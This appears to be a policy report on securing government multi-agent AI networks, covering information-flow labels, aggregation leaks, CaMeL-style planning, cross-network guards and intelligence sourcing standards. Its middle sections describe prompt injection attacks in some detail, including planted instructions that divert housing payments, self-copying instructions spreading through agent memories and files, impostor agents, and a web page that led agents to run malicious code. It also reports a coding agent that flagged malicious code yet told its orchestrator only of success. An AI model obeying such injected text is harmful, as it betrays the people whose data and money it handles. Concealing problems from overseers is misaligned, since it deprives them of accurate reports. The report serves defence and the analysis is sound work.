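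Models often leak information that they can identify as sensitive. *When Agents Talk, Secrets Travel* (2026) cites an earlier study in which models recognised sensitive content 98% of the time, yet leaked it in about a third of interactions. In a group-chat test in *MAGPIE* (2025), four models disclosed private data unprompted in 16% to 28.8% of cases, counting only word-for-word disclosures. Given these results, instructing a model to be discreet is a poor substitute for a control outside the model. Such a control also has to cover the messages between agents, which the benchmark *AgentLeak* (2026) measures separately from final answers.

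### Labels that travel with the data

One such control labels every piece of information and lets ordinary software decide where it may go. David Bell and Leonard LaPadula formulated the classic rules in the 1970s, and recent agent designs such as *SPA* (2026) still draw on them. A program may read only information at or below its own clearance, and it may write only to places at or above the level at which it is working. The ban on writing downwards is especially useful for agents because it works even if the model fails to recognise sensitive information. For example, a Top Secret agent cannot write anything to a Secret file.

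In 1976 Dorothy Denning described such labels as a lattice, a set in which any two labels have a least upper bound, meaning the lowest label that is at or above both. The output of a computation takes the least upper bound of its inputs' labels. If each label consists of a level *l* and a set of compartments *C*, then one label is at or below another when

(*l*₁, *C*₁) ⊑ (*l*₂, *C*₂) if *l*₁ ≤ *l*₂ and *C*₁ ⊆ *C*₂

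and the least upper bound of two labels, written ⊔, is

(*l*₁, *C*₁) ⊔ (*l*₂, *C*₂) = (max(*l*₁, *l*₂), *C*₁ ∪ *C*₂)

This example uses two levels, Secret and Top Secret, and two invented compartments, HARBOUR for informants in ports and LANTERN for satellite images. Together they make eight possible labels. If an agent summarises an informant's report labelled (Secret, {HARBOUR}) and an image analysis labelled (Top Secret, {LANTERN}), the summary's label is (Top Secret, {HARBOUR, LANTERN}). The results for four officers are as follows.

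| Officer | Clearance | Informant's report | Image analysis | Summary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Port officer | Secret, {HARBOUR} | Yes | No | No |
| Image analyst | Top Secret, {LANTERN} | No | Yes | No |
| Junior coordinator | Secret, {HARBOUR, LANTERN} | Yes | No | No |
| Senior coordinator | Top Secret, {HARBOUR, LANTERN} | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Only the senior coordinator can read the summary, although each of the others can read one of its sources. The label would be the same even if the summary contained only the fact that the port has two cranes.

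Labels can also list the permitted readers directly, as in *Flowsh* (2026), a command shell for agents that tracks information flow. A summary may then go only to people who are allowed to read all of its sources. This suits a benefits agency, which restricts some records to certain teams but has no Top Secret files.

### Why labels keep rising

Reading a new source can raise an agent's label or leave it unchanged, but never lower it. A human analyst who has read a Top Secret document can still copy out a paragraph marked unclassified, but software cannot easily allow an agent to do the same, because a model's output may depend on any part of its context. The cautious rule is to give everything the agent writes the label of everything it has read. After a morning's work, even a trivial message may be labeled Top Secret with a long list of compartments. According to *Agent Security is a Systems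 Problem* (2026), how finely to label an agent's context is still an open problem.

In a network, the rising label spreads from one agent to another. Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026) simulated this in *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, using randomly generated tasks of 20 tool calls, some of which returned sensitive data. An agent that received sensitive data kept the high label for the rest of the task and passed it on with its messages. The researchers counted the share of calls that either introduced the high label or ran under it, since a strict policy might block those calls.

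With five working agents and four sensitive calls, routing every message through a central orchestrator put about 5 percentage points more calls under the high label than directly linking the agents that needed each other's data. Once an orchestrator has relayed one sensitive result, it adds the label to everything else it relays. The housing network also routes messages through an orchestrator, so if the orchestrator handles the tenant's tax record, even a later request to confirm the postcode carries the tax label.

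Direct links reduce this spread but create more connections to monitor. Five fully connected agents have 10 links, and 20 have 190. Giving the sensitive tools to a few dedicated agents also helped. But no arrangement removed the problem, and Gregory and colleagues conclude that systems need a safe way to lower labels. Their simulation used no language model and treated every labelled call as a potential loss. It therefore shows how labels spread but doesn't measure how much work an agency would lose.

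Another partial remedy is to put classified material in a separate addendum. The executive order already requires agencies to do this whenever practicable if only a small part of a document is classified. In a network, one agent could write the main report from unclassified sources and another could write the addendum. Neither the first agent nor its report would then acquire the classified label.

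For everything else, someone needs the authority to release information below its calculated label. The executive order does not give this authority to the person who writes a summary, who must respect the original classification decisions. It also requires people who apply markings from source documents to be identifiable and to train at least every two years. These rules are written for people, so an agency would probably need a named officer to approve any marking an agent proposes.

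Some designs use a model to decide whether information can be released. In *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (2026), a separate model call compares the proposed output with the protected records and approves the output only if the two are unrelated. This is too strict for much government work. For example, a letter refusing housing support because of income would be blocked because it is related to the income record. The check also depends on a model's judgement, and one wrong approval discloses the data. A fixed rule, such as always allowing the tenant to receive the outcome of the claim, is safer where the agency can write one.

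### Facts that become sensitive together

Labels can also be too low. The least upper bound of two unclassified labels is unclassified, but two harmless facts may reveal a secret when combined. Suppose a military base's catering agent reports a large order of packed meals, its transport agent reports a bus booking, and its personnel agent reports that a unit's leave is cancelled. Each report is routine, but together they suggest that the unit is about to deploy, and roughly when.

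The executive order allows an agency to classify a compilation of unclassified items if together they reveal an additional connection that meets the standard for classification. An official can apply this rule when reviewing a finished report, but it is much harder to apply when an agent can assemble a new compilation for every question. A thousand items form 499,500 pairs and far more larger combinations, too many for anyone to review in advance.

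In NIST's February concept paper, Booth and colleagues asked how to determine the sensitivity of data that an agent has aggregated, and whether a user is authorised to see the combined answer. The CIA's chief AI officer, Lakshmi Raman, raised the same concern in FedScoop's *The most exciting AI trend for the CIA?* (2025). She said that agents could be drawing on several databases, and that confirming this was allowed under law, policy and data rules required extra compliance checks. She called the issue "huge", although she was discussing agents for business tasks such as help desks and forms. It would be more serious for agents using the databases behind intelligence analysis.

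Several agents can together reveal restricted information even if none of them holds all of it. *The Sum Leaks More Than Its Parts* (2025) studies cases where someone questions different agents and combines their harmless answers. In the housing case, a former partner might get the name of a school from one agent, a bus route from another and a landlord's name from a third, and use them to find a tenant who has moved to escape them. Each agent's check would allow its answer, because none of the answers contains the address.

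A single agent can also give away a secret in small pieces. Suppose the tax authority's agent never states an income but will say whether it is above a given figure. Twelve questions can find any whole-pound monthly income below £4,096, because each answer halves the remaining range and 2¹² = 4,096. *CAMP* (2026), a system for masking personal data in long conversations, addresses a related weakness of filters that check each message separately and so miss what has accumulated over the conversation.

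An agency can reduce these risks by recording what each person has learned from all its agents and checking new answers against that history. It can also limit the number of questions about one tenant and write rules for combinations it knows to be dangerous, though unforeseen combinations will still get through. The history is itself a sensitive compilation, so the agency has to protect it at least as carefully as the records it draws on.

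### Keeping real values away from the model

Reid and colleagues recommend a separate context for each task and each principal, because a model cannot disclose information it has never received. When the second analyst asks about the port, the harness starts a new instance of the research agent and loads only material that this analyst may read. The memory must also be separate, or the informant's report can still reach the analyst through a saved note. The agency loses some of the benefit of a shared assistant, since the agent can no longer tell one analyst that another has already answered the question.

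An agent sometimes has to handle private data that it doesn't need to know. Reid and colleagues suggest giving the agent placeholders instead. The payments agent could work with "pay [AMOUNT_1] to [ACCOUNT_1]", and a trusted program would fill in the real values after checking that the bank may receive them. If the agent put the same placeholders in an email to the landlord, the program would not fill in the account number.

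Placeholders work well for moving data but poorly for interpreting it. An agent cannot tell from "[INCOME_1]" whether a wage looks weekly or fortnightly. Ordinary software could compare the hidden income with the limit, but a model has to read the payslip first. Placeholders can also reveal information themselves, since any reader of "[MEDICAL_REPORT_1]" learns that the file contains a medical report.

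Reid and colleagues also list checks on outgoing messages, which are useful as a last defence. A filter can recognise an account number more reliably than it can recognise paraphrased information. For example, "She will need a ground-floor flat after the operation" contains no protected field but discloses information about the tenant's health.

### Plans that run as code

CaMeL, which Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2025, separates planning from reading. As *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) describes it, one model writes a plan from the user's request, and a second, which has no tools, processes the untrusted data. The plan is a short program that a conventional interpreter runs. For part of a housing claim, a simplified plan might be:

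```
income = read_income(tenant)
eligible = income < limit
send_letter(tenant, eligible)
```

The planning model writes these lines without seeing the income. When the interpreter runs the first line, it attaches the record's source and permitted readers to the income. The result in the second line inherits those restrictions because it depends on the income. Before the third line runs, the interpreter checks whether the tenant may receive the result. If the plan had addressed the letter to the landlord, the interpreter would have blocked it unless the agency had written a rule allowing landlords to learn the outcome.

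This design also limits the spread of labels. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) points out that an agent's context label can quickly become too restrictive. A planner that does not read the data can keep a less restrictive label, while the interpreter tracks restrictions on individual values. This is much more precise than giving one label to everything the agent has seen.

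CaMeL's protection does not automatically extend from one agent to a network. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) found in *Can CaMeLs Talk?* that when an orchestrator inserts a value into the text of a request to another agent, the receiving agent treats the whole request as a trusted instruction and has no record of where the value came from. An attacker can exploit this even if every agent runs CaMeL correctly. Their remedy, multi-CaMeL, sends instructions and data through separate channels. The interpreter rejects any instruction that depends on a tool's output, and each data value keeps its restrictions when it reaches the next agent.

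Peters-Gill and colleagues measured the loss in task success, in percentage points, on 112 professional tasks in which an orchestrator assigns work to four specialised sub-agents.

| Models | Running CaMeL in each agent | Further loss from multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|
| Average of all five models | 21.6 | 3.2 |
| Average of Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, the two strongest | 13.4 | 0.85 |

The full system therefore lowered the two strongest models' success rates by about 14 points, or one task in seven. This is partly because the planner has to write the program before anyone has seen the data. For example, a plan for the housing claim might have no step for a payslip without a pay period, and the agent could not improvise one as an ordinary agent would. The agency could pass such claims to a caseworker, so an unfinished claim is easier to accept than a wrong decision.

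Protecting confidential data could disrupt agents' work more than the experiment by Peters-Gill and colleagues suggests. They switched off the rules about who may receive which data because they were studying whether untrusted data could change an agent's plan. An agency that switched those rules on would block more actions, including legitimate ones if the rules were too strict. The experiment also does not show how well CaMeL prevents accidental disclosure.

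An agent's choice of action can also reveal a value that it never sends. If the plan contacts the fraud team only when a tenant's income exceeds the limit, the team can infer from the contact that the income is over the limit. Multi-CaMeL allows data to determine which planned branch runs, so an agency would need a further rule to prevent such leaks. The interpreter is also a weakness because CaMeL's plans are written in Python. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) argues that features of Python make strong guarantees about information flow difficult, and that a simpler language designed for security would be more robust.

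### Exchanges between classified networks

Besides labeling data, governments keep Top Secret data out of unclassified systems by running separate networks, with separate computers, for different classification levels. In June 2026, U.S. President Trump signed a policy that designates the director of the National Security Agency as national manager for national security systems, which include classified networks (Edwards, 2026, *Trump Releases National Security Systems Cybersecurity Policy*). The Defense Department plans to put frontier models on its secret and top-secret networks, which raises the question of how agents on different networks could work together.

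Information is easier to move up than down, because Bell and LaPadula's rules allow a program to write to a higher classification level. An agency can use a data diode, a device that physically carries signals only one way. An unclassified agent could send shipping records through it to a Top Secret agent, and nothing could come back through it. The receiving network still has to check incoming files for malicious content.

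A one-way link into a more classified network does not let agents converse, because even a one-word reply, such as the status of an A2A task, would carry information down to the lower network. A question can reveal more than a reply. If a Top Secret agent asked an unclassified register about one ship, the register's operator would learn which ship interested the agency. The usual solution is to copy the whole register to the higher network in advance and search it there. This takes more storage, and the agent's data is only as current as the last copy.

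Some information has to move to a less classified network, such as a warning to a port authority that has no access to secret intelligence. The agency can send it through a guard, a system between the two networks that lets through only approved messages. The Top Secret agent would fill in a fixed form, the guard would check each field against a list of allowed values, and an authorised officer would approve the release. Free text is much harder to check, because a sentence that looks harmless may contain a detail that only one informant could have known.

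A fixed form also limits how much information can leak if both the agent and the officer make a mistake. With 20 ports, 30 dates and three levels of risk, the form can express 1,800 messages, so each one carries at most about 11 bits (log₂ 1,800 ≈ 10.8). A paragraph of prose can carry hundreds of bits. But the limit applies to each message, and an agent that sends a thousand forms can still disclose a great deal, partly through their timing. The agency therefore has to limit the number of messages and may need to release them at fixed times.

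## How hostile instructions spread from agent to agent

A guard that accepts only fixed fields stops secrets from leaving a network in free text, and similar forms can help keep unwanted instructions out. Agents need this protection because they constantly read text that their owners did not write. In the housing case, the tenancy agreement, the payslips and the tenant's letters all come from outside the agency, and any of them could contain a command addressed to the records agent. Security researchers call such text a prompt injection when an agent wrongly treats it as an instruction. In a network, an agent that accepts the instruction can pass it to other agents that never see the document.

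### Why models follow instructions in data

A conventional database can keep commands and data apart. When a clerk types a surname into a search box, well-written software sends the surname separately from the command, so the database will not run it as a command whatever the clerk types. A language model has no such separation. The harness joins the developer's instructions, the user's request, documents and other agents' messages into one sequence, and any part of it can influence what the model writes next, as Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026) point out in *AgentWorm*. Developers can mark the parts and train the model to give some of them priority, but training only makes the model more likely to follow that priority and does not guarantee it.

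An agent also can't ignore every instruction it finds in a document. The assessment agent must apply the eligibility guidance but not a sentence in the tenant's letter telling it to skip the income test. *You Told Me to Do It* (2026), a study of agents that leak private data after reading instructional text, concludes that the agents comply because of how developers design them to follow instructions, not because of a bug. OpenAI has said much the same, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI admits prompt injection may never be fully solved*.

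Agents are more likely to follow a hostile instruction in some places than in others. In *Where You Inject Matters*, Guo, Liu and colleagues (2026) placed identical instructions in 36 parts of the environments where agents use tools, write code and do office work. An agent running on GPT-5.4 followed an unsafe instruction 2.6 times as often in a project's documentation as in a code or data file, perhaps because documentation normally tells programmers what to do. When an injection failed, the agent usually ignored it without explicitly rejecting it, so an agency cannot count on its agents to report failed attacks.

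Building a model for agent work may weaken its caution. *Same Payload, Different Channel* (2026) compared five such models with five general ones. Both groups followed hostile instructions less often when the instructions were in the information attached to a tool than when they were in a chat with the same tools available. The difference was about 36 percentage points for the general models but only 12 for the agent models.

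Agents can be more likely to follow a hostile instruction when it comes from another agent. In *The Dark Side of LLMs*, Lupinacci, Pironti and colleagues (2025) tried to make agents built on 18 models available in mid-2025 install malicious software. Seventeen models did so at least once when the instruction was in the prompt, 15 when it was in a document, and all 18 when another agent passed it on. Gemini 2.5 Pro, for example, did not follow the instruction in the document but did follow it when it came from another agent.

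These figures count any success in up to 18 trials, so they don't show how often each model failed. The receiving agent's only job was to carry out the other agent's instructions, so the result may partly reflect that job rather than a general trust in AI agents. But sub-agents in ordinary networks have much the same job. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) notes that they typically execute an orchestrator's instructions without checking them independently.

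### One document's path through the housing network

Suppose an attacker wants the agency to send a tenant's housing support to the wrong bank account. The attacker puts an instruction in a tenancy agreement that someone uploads to the claim, in a passage a caseworker would probably not notice. While looking for the rent and the landlord's name, the records agent's model may treat the passage as part of its task. The agent cannot change bank details, but it can pass the request on by reporting that the landlord's account needs updating before payment. Two handoffs later, the payments agent makes the change, becoming a confused deputy even though it never read the agreement.

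When one agent passes on a hostile instruction in its own words, nothing in the request may point to the attacker. Microsoft Research's *Red-teaming a network of agents* (2026) describes a case on a live internal platform with over 100 agents, each acting for a person. The testers told one agent that it was a second agent's "onboarding buddy" and should ask that agent about its setup. The first agent wrote its own friendly questionnaire, which did not mention the testers. Over five messages, the second agent disclosed the disability accommodation, medical schedule, pharmacy and emergency contact of the person it acted for.

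Each step in such a chain can fail. If the records agent accepts the text 20% of the time, relays half of what it accepts, and the payments agent acts on half of the relayed requests, the attack succeeds in 5% of attempts (0.2 × 0.5 × 0.5). The agency can stop the attack by blocking any one step. But anyone can submit a claim, and in 100 independent attempts the chance of at least one success is over 99% (1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰).

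### Hijacking a team through one page

In *Multi-Agent Systems Execute Arbitrary Malicious Code*, Triedman, Jha and Shmatikov (2025) measured how often an attack succeeds through a whole chain of agents. They built systems with three open-source multi-agent frameworks and asked each system to open a web page they had prepared. The page imitated a routine error report. The agent that read it passed the report on as the status of its own task, and the system based its next step on that report. Averaged across models, the systems ran malicious code in 45% to 64% of trials, depending on the framework and layout. Existing prompt injections succeeded in at most 1% of trials.

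GPT-4o never ran such malicious code when a user asked for it directly, but systems built on GPT-4o did so in 58% to 90% of trials with the page. In several other runs, a coding agent recognised the code as malicious and wrote a warning beside it, but reported only success to the orchestrator. The orchestrator then told it to run the code. The records agent likewise left the missing pay period out of its report.

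These models date from 2024, and newer ones resist single injections much better. Microsoft found Claude Sonnet 4.5 nearly immune to injections in a simulated marketplace where smaller models had shown serious weaknesses, but it reported that even GPT-5 struggled once agents could pass messages across a network.

### Instructions that copy themselves

An injection can also tell an agent to include the same text in whatever it writes next. *Prompt Infection* (2024), by Donghyun Lee and Mo Tiwari, showed that such self-copying text usually did more damage than other injected text. *A Survey of Attacks on Large Language Models* (2025) reports that infection spread faster when all agents could read a shared message history. In decentralised networks, the number of infected agents followed a logistic curve, rising slowly, then quickly, then levelling off as uninfected agents ran out.

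On Microsoft's internal platform, the testers sent one agent a message that presented the attack as a relay game. The message reached all six agents in the test group, and each disclosed private data, chose the next target and forwarded the instructions. It then circulated for over twelve minutes and used more than 100 model calls, which the platform billed to the victims. This was a single case, so it does not show how often such attacks succeed.

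*Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026) reports rates of spread for recent models, using assistants that could not contact one another. The researchers simulated 36 workplaces and social settings in which each person had an assistant with a private memory, and files moved only when people exchanged them. One assistant read a file containing hostile text. To spread, the text had to enter that assistant's memory, reappear in an unrelated file and enter the memory of the next assistant to read that file. Paraphrasing weakened the text, so a service run by the attacker restored the original wording each time.

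| Model | Assistants that stored the attacker's goal | Runs that infected at least one assistant | Runs that reached a fourth assistant in a chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 38% | 80% | 24% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 47% | 78% | 44% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 85% | 99% | 61% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 98% | 100% | 76% |

The attacker's goals ranged from making assistants record a preference for a soft drink to making them repeatedly run the attacker's software, so the averages do not show how readily a plainly harmful goal would spread. The researchers also tuned the attack separately for each model. But nearly all infected assistants sent files to the attacker's service, so the attack leaked data even when the goal was harmless.

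Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) found in *Mind Viruses* that harmful ideas spread less well than harmless ones. In teams of six coding agents, an ideology of AI supremacy spread among agents running Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek V3.2 and a Qwen 3.5 model, but not among those running GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 or Claude Haiku 4.5. Enthusiasm for whale conservation did spread among the Haiku agents. This offers a benefits agency only limited reassurance, because a hostile request to update a bank account also looks harmless.

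### How the shape of the network changes the spread

If each compromised agent contacts *n* clean agents, and each of those accepts the instruction with probability *p*, then it compromises on average

*R* = *np*

new agents. The infection grows while *R* is above 1 and tends to die out when *R* is below 1. At *p* = 0.25, for example, each agent would need more than four contacts. A defence can therefore slow the spread by reducing either the number of contacts or the chance of acceptance.

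*Collective Hallucination in Multi-Agent LLMs* (2026) estimated that *R* for false claims was 0.86 when agents formed a ring and 1.21 in a network where a few agents had many links. *Contagion Networks* (2026) studied how agents that evaluate work pick up one another's preferences. The preferences faded along a chain of three identical models but grew stronger when each was connected to the other two. False claims and preferences may not spread exactly as hostile instructions do.

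Papadopoulos and colleagues tested the effect of team shape more directly. Adoption was much lower when the first infected agent could reach the team through only one other agent. But they had developed most of these attacks on fully connected teams, and an attacker who prepared for the bottleneck might do better. In Triedman and colleagues' small teams, shape hardly mattered. Attacks on one framework succeeded 58% of the time with either a central orchestrator or a fixed speaking order.

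In runs of 30 agents, *Share-Borne AI Virus* found that 53% of infected agents infected no other agents, while the most infectious 20% caused 69% of transmissions. The three largest spreaders were each the most widely read agent in their run. In the housing network, the orchestrator is the most widely read agent because every sub-agent reads what it writes. It is the best place for a filter, and its compromise would do the most harm.

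The evidence that using different models makes a network safer is weak, even though they do not all share the same weaknesses. Every run in *Share-Borne AI Virus* used a single model, and in *Contagion Networks* a mixture of models amplified preferences. The choice of model for each job probably matters more. An agency that saves money by having its cheapest model read documents may put its least resistant agent where hostile text enters.

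### Other ways in

Guidance from the Australian Signals Directorate and its Five Eyes partners describes several ways to attack agents without tricking a model with a document. Someone who steals an agent's credentials can give orders in its name, and monitoring software may miss this because the orders come from a familiar identity. Attackers can also alter a message on its way between agents, or record a genuine one and send it again. For example, resending an approved payment instruction could make a payments agent pay twice.

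Imitation works because agents often choose tools and partners by name and description. An attacker can publish a tool or agent whose name resembles a legitimate one, and the guidance warns that agents more often choose tools with persuasive descriptions. Imitation agents can also vouch for one another. Microsoft's testers registered three agents with official-sounding names, and each contacted the victims about the same invented audit, naming the other two as colleagues who could confirm it. Many victims complied, and one added the testers' text to its own standing instructions. Some refused, including one that replied that several agents making the same claim did not prove their authority.

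A compromised supplier may be the hardest to detect, because the agency has already decided to trust it. Zhang and colleagues tested a self-copying attack on OpenClaw, an open-source platform for personal agents whose users can install add-ons from a public marketplace. In 2,250 trials with five models, the attack succeeded 63% of the time overall and 82% of the time when it arrived as an add-on. It travelled up to five hops. Add-ons went through automated malware scans, but the marketplace did not require anyone to review the code, and an installed add-on had all the permissions of its host agent. A benefits agency would face a similar risk if an update to a contractor's payslip reader changed the tool's description, since the description goes straight into the model's context.

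### What the defences stop

**Authenticated messages.** The Five Eyes guidance recommends that agents check each other's certificates and refuse any agent missing from a trusted register. This stops many impostors and exposes messages altered in transit. A replayed message may still pass unless the receiver also checks a unique number or timestamp. Authentication proves only who sent a message, so it would not stop the bank account attack, in which the real records agent sends the false request.

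Marking where content came from would help more. *Prompt Infection* tested a tag showing that a message came from an agent, and the tag significantly reduced infections when combined with other defences. An agency could also record the origin of each request, so that the payments agent's harness could reject a change of account that came only from an uploaded file.

The guidance suggests separate roles for agents that read, direct and act. The agency also has to restrict what passes between them, for example to a form with fields for the rent, the landlord and the account. In Lupinacci and colleagues' test, the agent that read the document had no access to the computer's command line, so it sent a request to an agent that did. Plans written as code enforce a similar boundary inside software. A form can still carry a false account number, so the agency should check the number against a source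 that the sender of the document does not control.

Gizmodo reported that Google has tried a separate model that checks whether an agent's plan matches the user's intent and never sees outside content. Hostile text cannot reach this model directly, but a compromised agent might still write a plan that looks harmless.

**Approved lists.** An agency can limit its agents to approved tools, versions and outside addresses. An address list would have blocked the attacker's service in *Share-Borne AI Virus*, but assistants could still have passed on the hostile text from memory, though less accurately. A list also doesn't protect against a compromised product from an approved supplier. Keeping a tool at one version gives the agency time to inspect updates, but it also delays security fixes.

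Dividing a network into segments with few links between them reduces how many agents a compromised one can reach. Zhang and colleagues found that OpenClaw's sandbox stopped their attack completely, but almost none of the public configurations they examined used the controls that could have broken the infection cycle. Segments also have to exchange some files to be useful, and *Share-Borne AI Virus* shows that files are enough to spread an attack. Microsoft Research suggested limiting how many times agents can forward a message and quarantining suspected outbreaks, but did not measure how well these steps work.

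**Filters and warnings.** In *Share-Borne AI Virus*, a ready-made classifier flagged every infected memory from the main attack, but also 4 of 24 harmless memories that resembled instructions. Papadopoulos and colleagues found that adding a short warning about self-spreading ideas to each agent's instructions made the agents almost completely immune. Both measures are easy enough to be worth adopting, but these results do not show how well they would work against an attacker who had tested the attack on the same filter or warning.

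### When the attacker is a foreign state

A state can afford the testing needed to find a working attack. The search for one on GPT-5.6 Luna took 4,002 trial jobs, and the researchers abandoned a similar search against Grok 4.6 after 571 because of its cost. By then, the attack was reaching a second assistant in about a fifth of cases. Stronger models may make an attack too expensive for a petty fraudster but not for an intelligence service targeting a ministry.

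Inside knowledge makes the search more efficient. Guo and colleagues found that even advanced models could not reliably choose the best place for an injection. However, an attacker program trained on the results of its attempts did better when it could optimise both wording and placement. An outsider would have to guess which files the housing agents treat as guidance. A state with a source inside the agency could learn this, build a copy of the network and practise on it without triggering an alarm. It could also recruit someone at a supplier.

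An intelligence agency has a further problem because it collects what its adversaries write. A state that expects the agency's AI agents to read its official websites, or documents it lets them intercept, can put hostile instructions there without breaking into anything. The state may also choose an effect less obvious than a diverted payment. An instruction to omit one shipping company from summaries would probably set off no alarm, because each summary would still look normal.

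A delayed attack is also harder to recover from. In a 30-agent run from *Share-Borne AI Virus*, capped at 60 time steps, one file kept infecting new readers for 41 steps and caused 22 of the 30 infections. Other chains of infection stopped for more than 20 steps and then resumed when someone opened an old file. Clearing an agent's memory does not end such an outbreak, because the next infected file can start it again. The agency has to find every file and memory that descends from the original document, and it can do this only if it has kept provenance records for longer than the attacker waited.

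## Applying intelligence tradecraft to work done by agents

Provenance records can show which document a sentence came from, but not whether the document supports the sentence or whether the document's author was in a position to know. Intelligence agencies have rules about both, because the people who read their assessments can rarely examine the evidence. In *ai and expertise*, Martin, a counterintelligence analyst writing under a pen name, describes intelligence as decision-makers delegating "their senses and sense-making" to an intelligence service. Similarly, every agent in a network after the first depends on an account of evidence it may never see.

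### The analytic and sourcing directives

The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the US intelligence agencies, sets the rules for analysis in Intelligence Community Directive 203 and for citing sources in Directive 206. Directive 203 followed the failure of the October 2002 estimate of Iraq's weapons programmes, which expressed confidence without explaining it, according to the National Intelligence University. Congress responded in 2004 with a law requiring reviews of how well intelligence products convey uncertainty, and ODNI issued the first version of the directive in 2007. The current version is ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015). Later amendments did not change the standards but added a requirement to train analysts in them every year.

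The directive requires analysts to be objective, independent of politics and timely, and to use all available sources. It also lists nine tradecraft standards, four of which matter most for agents. Analysts must describe the quality of their sources, including what access each source had and why it might deceive. They must state how likely their major judgments are and how firm the basis for them is. They must distinguish evidence from assumptions and judgments. They must also weigh plausible alternatives, especially when uncertainty is high or an unlikely event would have serious effects.

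Analysts have to express likelihood in fixed terms:

| Term | Equivalent | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance | Remote | 1–5% |
| Very unlikely | Highly improbable | 5–20% |
| Unlikely | Improbable | 20–45% |
| Roughly even chance | Roughly even odds | 45–55% |
| Likely | Probable | 55–80% |
| Very likely | Highly probable | 80–95% |
| Almost certain | Nearly certain | 95–99% |

"Possibly" is not on the scale. Confidence is separate from likelihood because it concerns the evidence. An analyst may judge that some ships will likely sail but have low confidence in that judgment because it depends on one informant. The directive forbids stating a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence because readers tend to confuse them.

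Directive 206, ODNI's *Sourcing Requirements for Disseminated Analytic Products*, dates from January 2015, according to the list in the Federation of American Scientists' *Intelligence Community Directives*. It requires an endnote for every source on which a judgment depends, and the endnote should lead to the "most original source" that gives the information in usable form. A short description of the source covers details such as its access, its possible bias and the age of its information. An analyst who substantially changes an intelligence report's description of a source must say so and explain why. ODNI also strongly encourages a summary of the whole source base, showing which sources really corroborate one another.

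The directive counts any discrete piece of information that contributes to the analysis as a source, and this includes an agent's summary. Without the rule about original sources, a drafting agent in a network could cite the summary it received from another agent, and the endnote would lead the reader to that summary instead of the original source.

### Rules for AI-written work

Neither directive mentions AI, but ODNI has since issued two documents that do. Federal News Network reported that in December 2024 ODNI updated Standard 206-01, which covers public and commercial information, including services that use AI. According to Pangea Research, the standard requires analysts to cite an AI tool in enough detail for a reader to judge what it contributed, because a different prompt or different settings can change a model's results. If a data provider is not the original source, the citation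 should also include who created the data and any later changes to it.

Directive 505, ODNI's *Artificial Intelligence* (January 2025), keeps staff responsible for analysis that draws on AI. Recipients must be told, for example through a watermark, when AI has produced or substantially influenced the data they receive, unless security or operational reasons prevent it. AI systems must let staff comply with Directives 203 and 206, and must keep inputs traceable to outputs "to the maximum extent practicable".

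A watermark alone would show the reader of a network's product that a model was involved somewhere, but not that a translation agent strengthened a verb. A log of each agent's exact input would show that change, so the traceability requirement is more useful than the watermark requirement. Most of Directive 505 does not apply to free, unmodified AI services that an analyst uses on the same terms as the public.

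These documents apply existing standards to AI instead of creating separate ones for analysis that agents write. That could change, since in March 2026 ODNI was developing a policy framework and standards to speed up AI adoption, according to Defense One's *ODNI is building a framework to boost spy agencies’ AI adoption* (2026).

In April 2026 the CIA's deputy director, Michael Ellis, announced the agency's first AI-generated intelligence report, but little about it is public. Government Executive's article omits the report's subject, the model used, and how much officers reviewed and rewrote. "Generated" could mean anything from summarising foreign broadcasts to judging a government's intentions, and tradecraft standards are much harder to meet for such a judgment than for a summary. The announcement is therefore evidence that the CIA is willing to use AI to generate intelligence reports,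 but not of how good this one was.

CIA director John Ratcliffe said in June that the agency would "take smart risks, experiment, and course correct" (CIA, *Director Ratcliffe Delivers Remarks at Amazon web services summit*, 2026). He also said that good intelligence would always need human judgment. But correcting course depends on noticing mistakes, and an overstated probability is hard to notice because an analyst may have been right to call an event "likely" even if it doesn't happen.

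### An assessment that passes through five agents

Suppose an analyst asks a network whether a foreign navy will move its patrol ships out of a port this month. The best evidence is an article in a local newspaper. It quotes a fuel supplier who says the ships might leave, and it notes that the supplier has no access to the naval base. A separate report from a shipyard says one ship's engine is in pieces.

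| Agent | What it passes on | What is lost |
|---|---|---|
| Search | The article and two others that repeat it | Contrary evidence from the shipyard |
| Translation | "A fuel supplier with no access to the base says the ships are likely to leave this month." | The source's uncertainty |
| Summary | "A port source says the ships are likely to leave this month." | The source's lack of access |
| Drafting | "The ships will likely leave this month to join an exercise." | The line between evidence and judgment, and the alternatives |
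| Checking | "Approved. Likelihood term is on the scale and a source is cited." | The last chance to notice |

The search agent looks for text about ships leaving port, so the shipyard report ranks low in its results because it doesn't mention a departure. Under Directive 203, analysts should consider contrary information and identify gaps. But the later agents cannot weigh a report they never received, and nothing they did receive indicates that it is missing.

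Changing "possibly" to "likely" does more damage than an ordinary mistranslation because "likely" has a defined meaning on the scale, a probability of 55% to 80%. The scale applies to analysts' own judgments, not to the wording of sources. But once the translation agent has written "likely", the drafting agent can no longer distinguish a supplier's guess from an analyst's judgment. Keeping the original word beside the translation would preserve the difference and let someone who knows the language check the translation.

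A summary agent told to be brief may well replace the original description with "a port source", which is shorter and not strictly false. In an intelligence report, Directive 206 would require someone to flag and justify such a change. In Sun and colleagues' experiment, models weakened binding conditions in a similar way when they rewrote them. Software can prevent this loss by copying the original description of the source unchanged through every handoff.

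The drafting agent inferred the exercise. The inference may be reasonable, but the sentence presents it as part of what the source reported. The draft also omits other explanations, such as the supplier having misread a routine fuel order. Models may be especially prone to fill gaps in what a source reported. NSDPI's *Expert Panel Scrutinizes the Tradecraft Implications of AI* (2026), an account of a conference at the University of Virginia, reports that the researcher Rebecca Hersman warned of AI's reluctance to reveal that it doesn't know an answer. Wayne McCool, a former senior intelligence official on the same panel, was more hopeful and thought AI would help analysts with confidence levels if experts integrated it properly.

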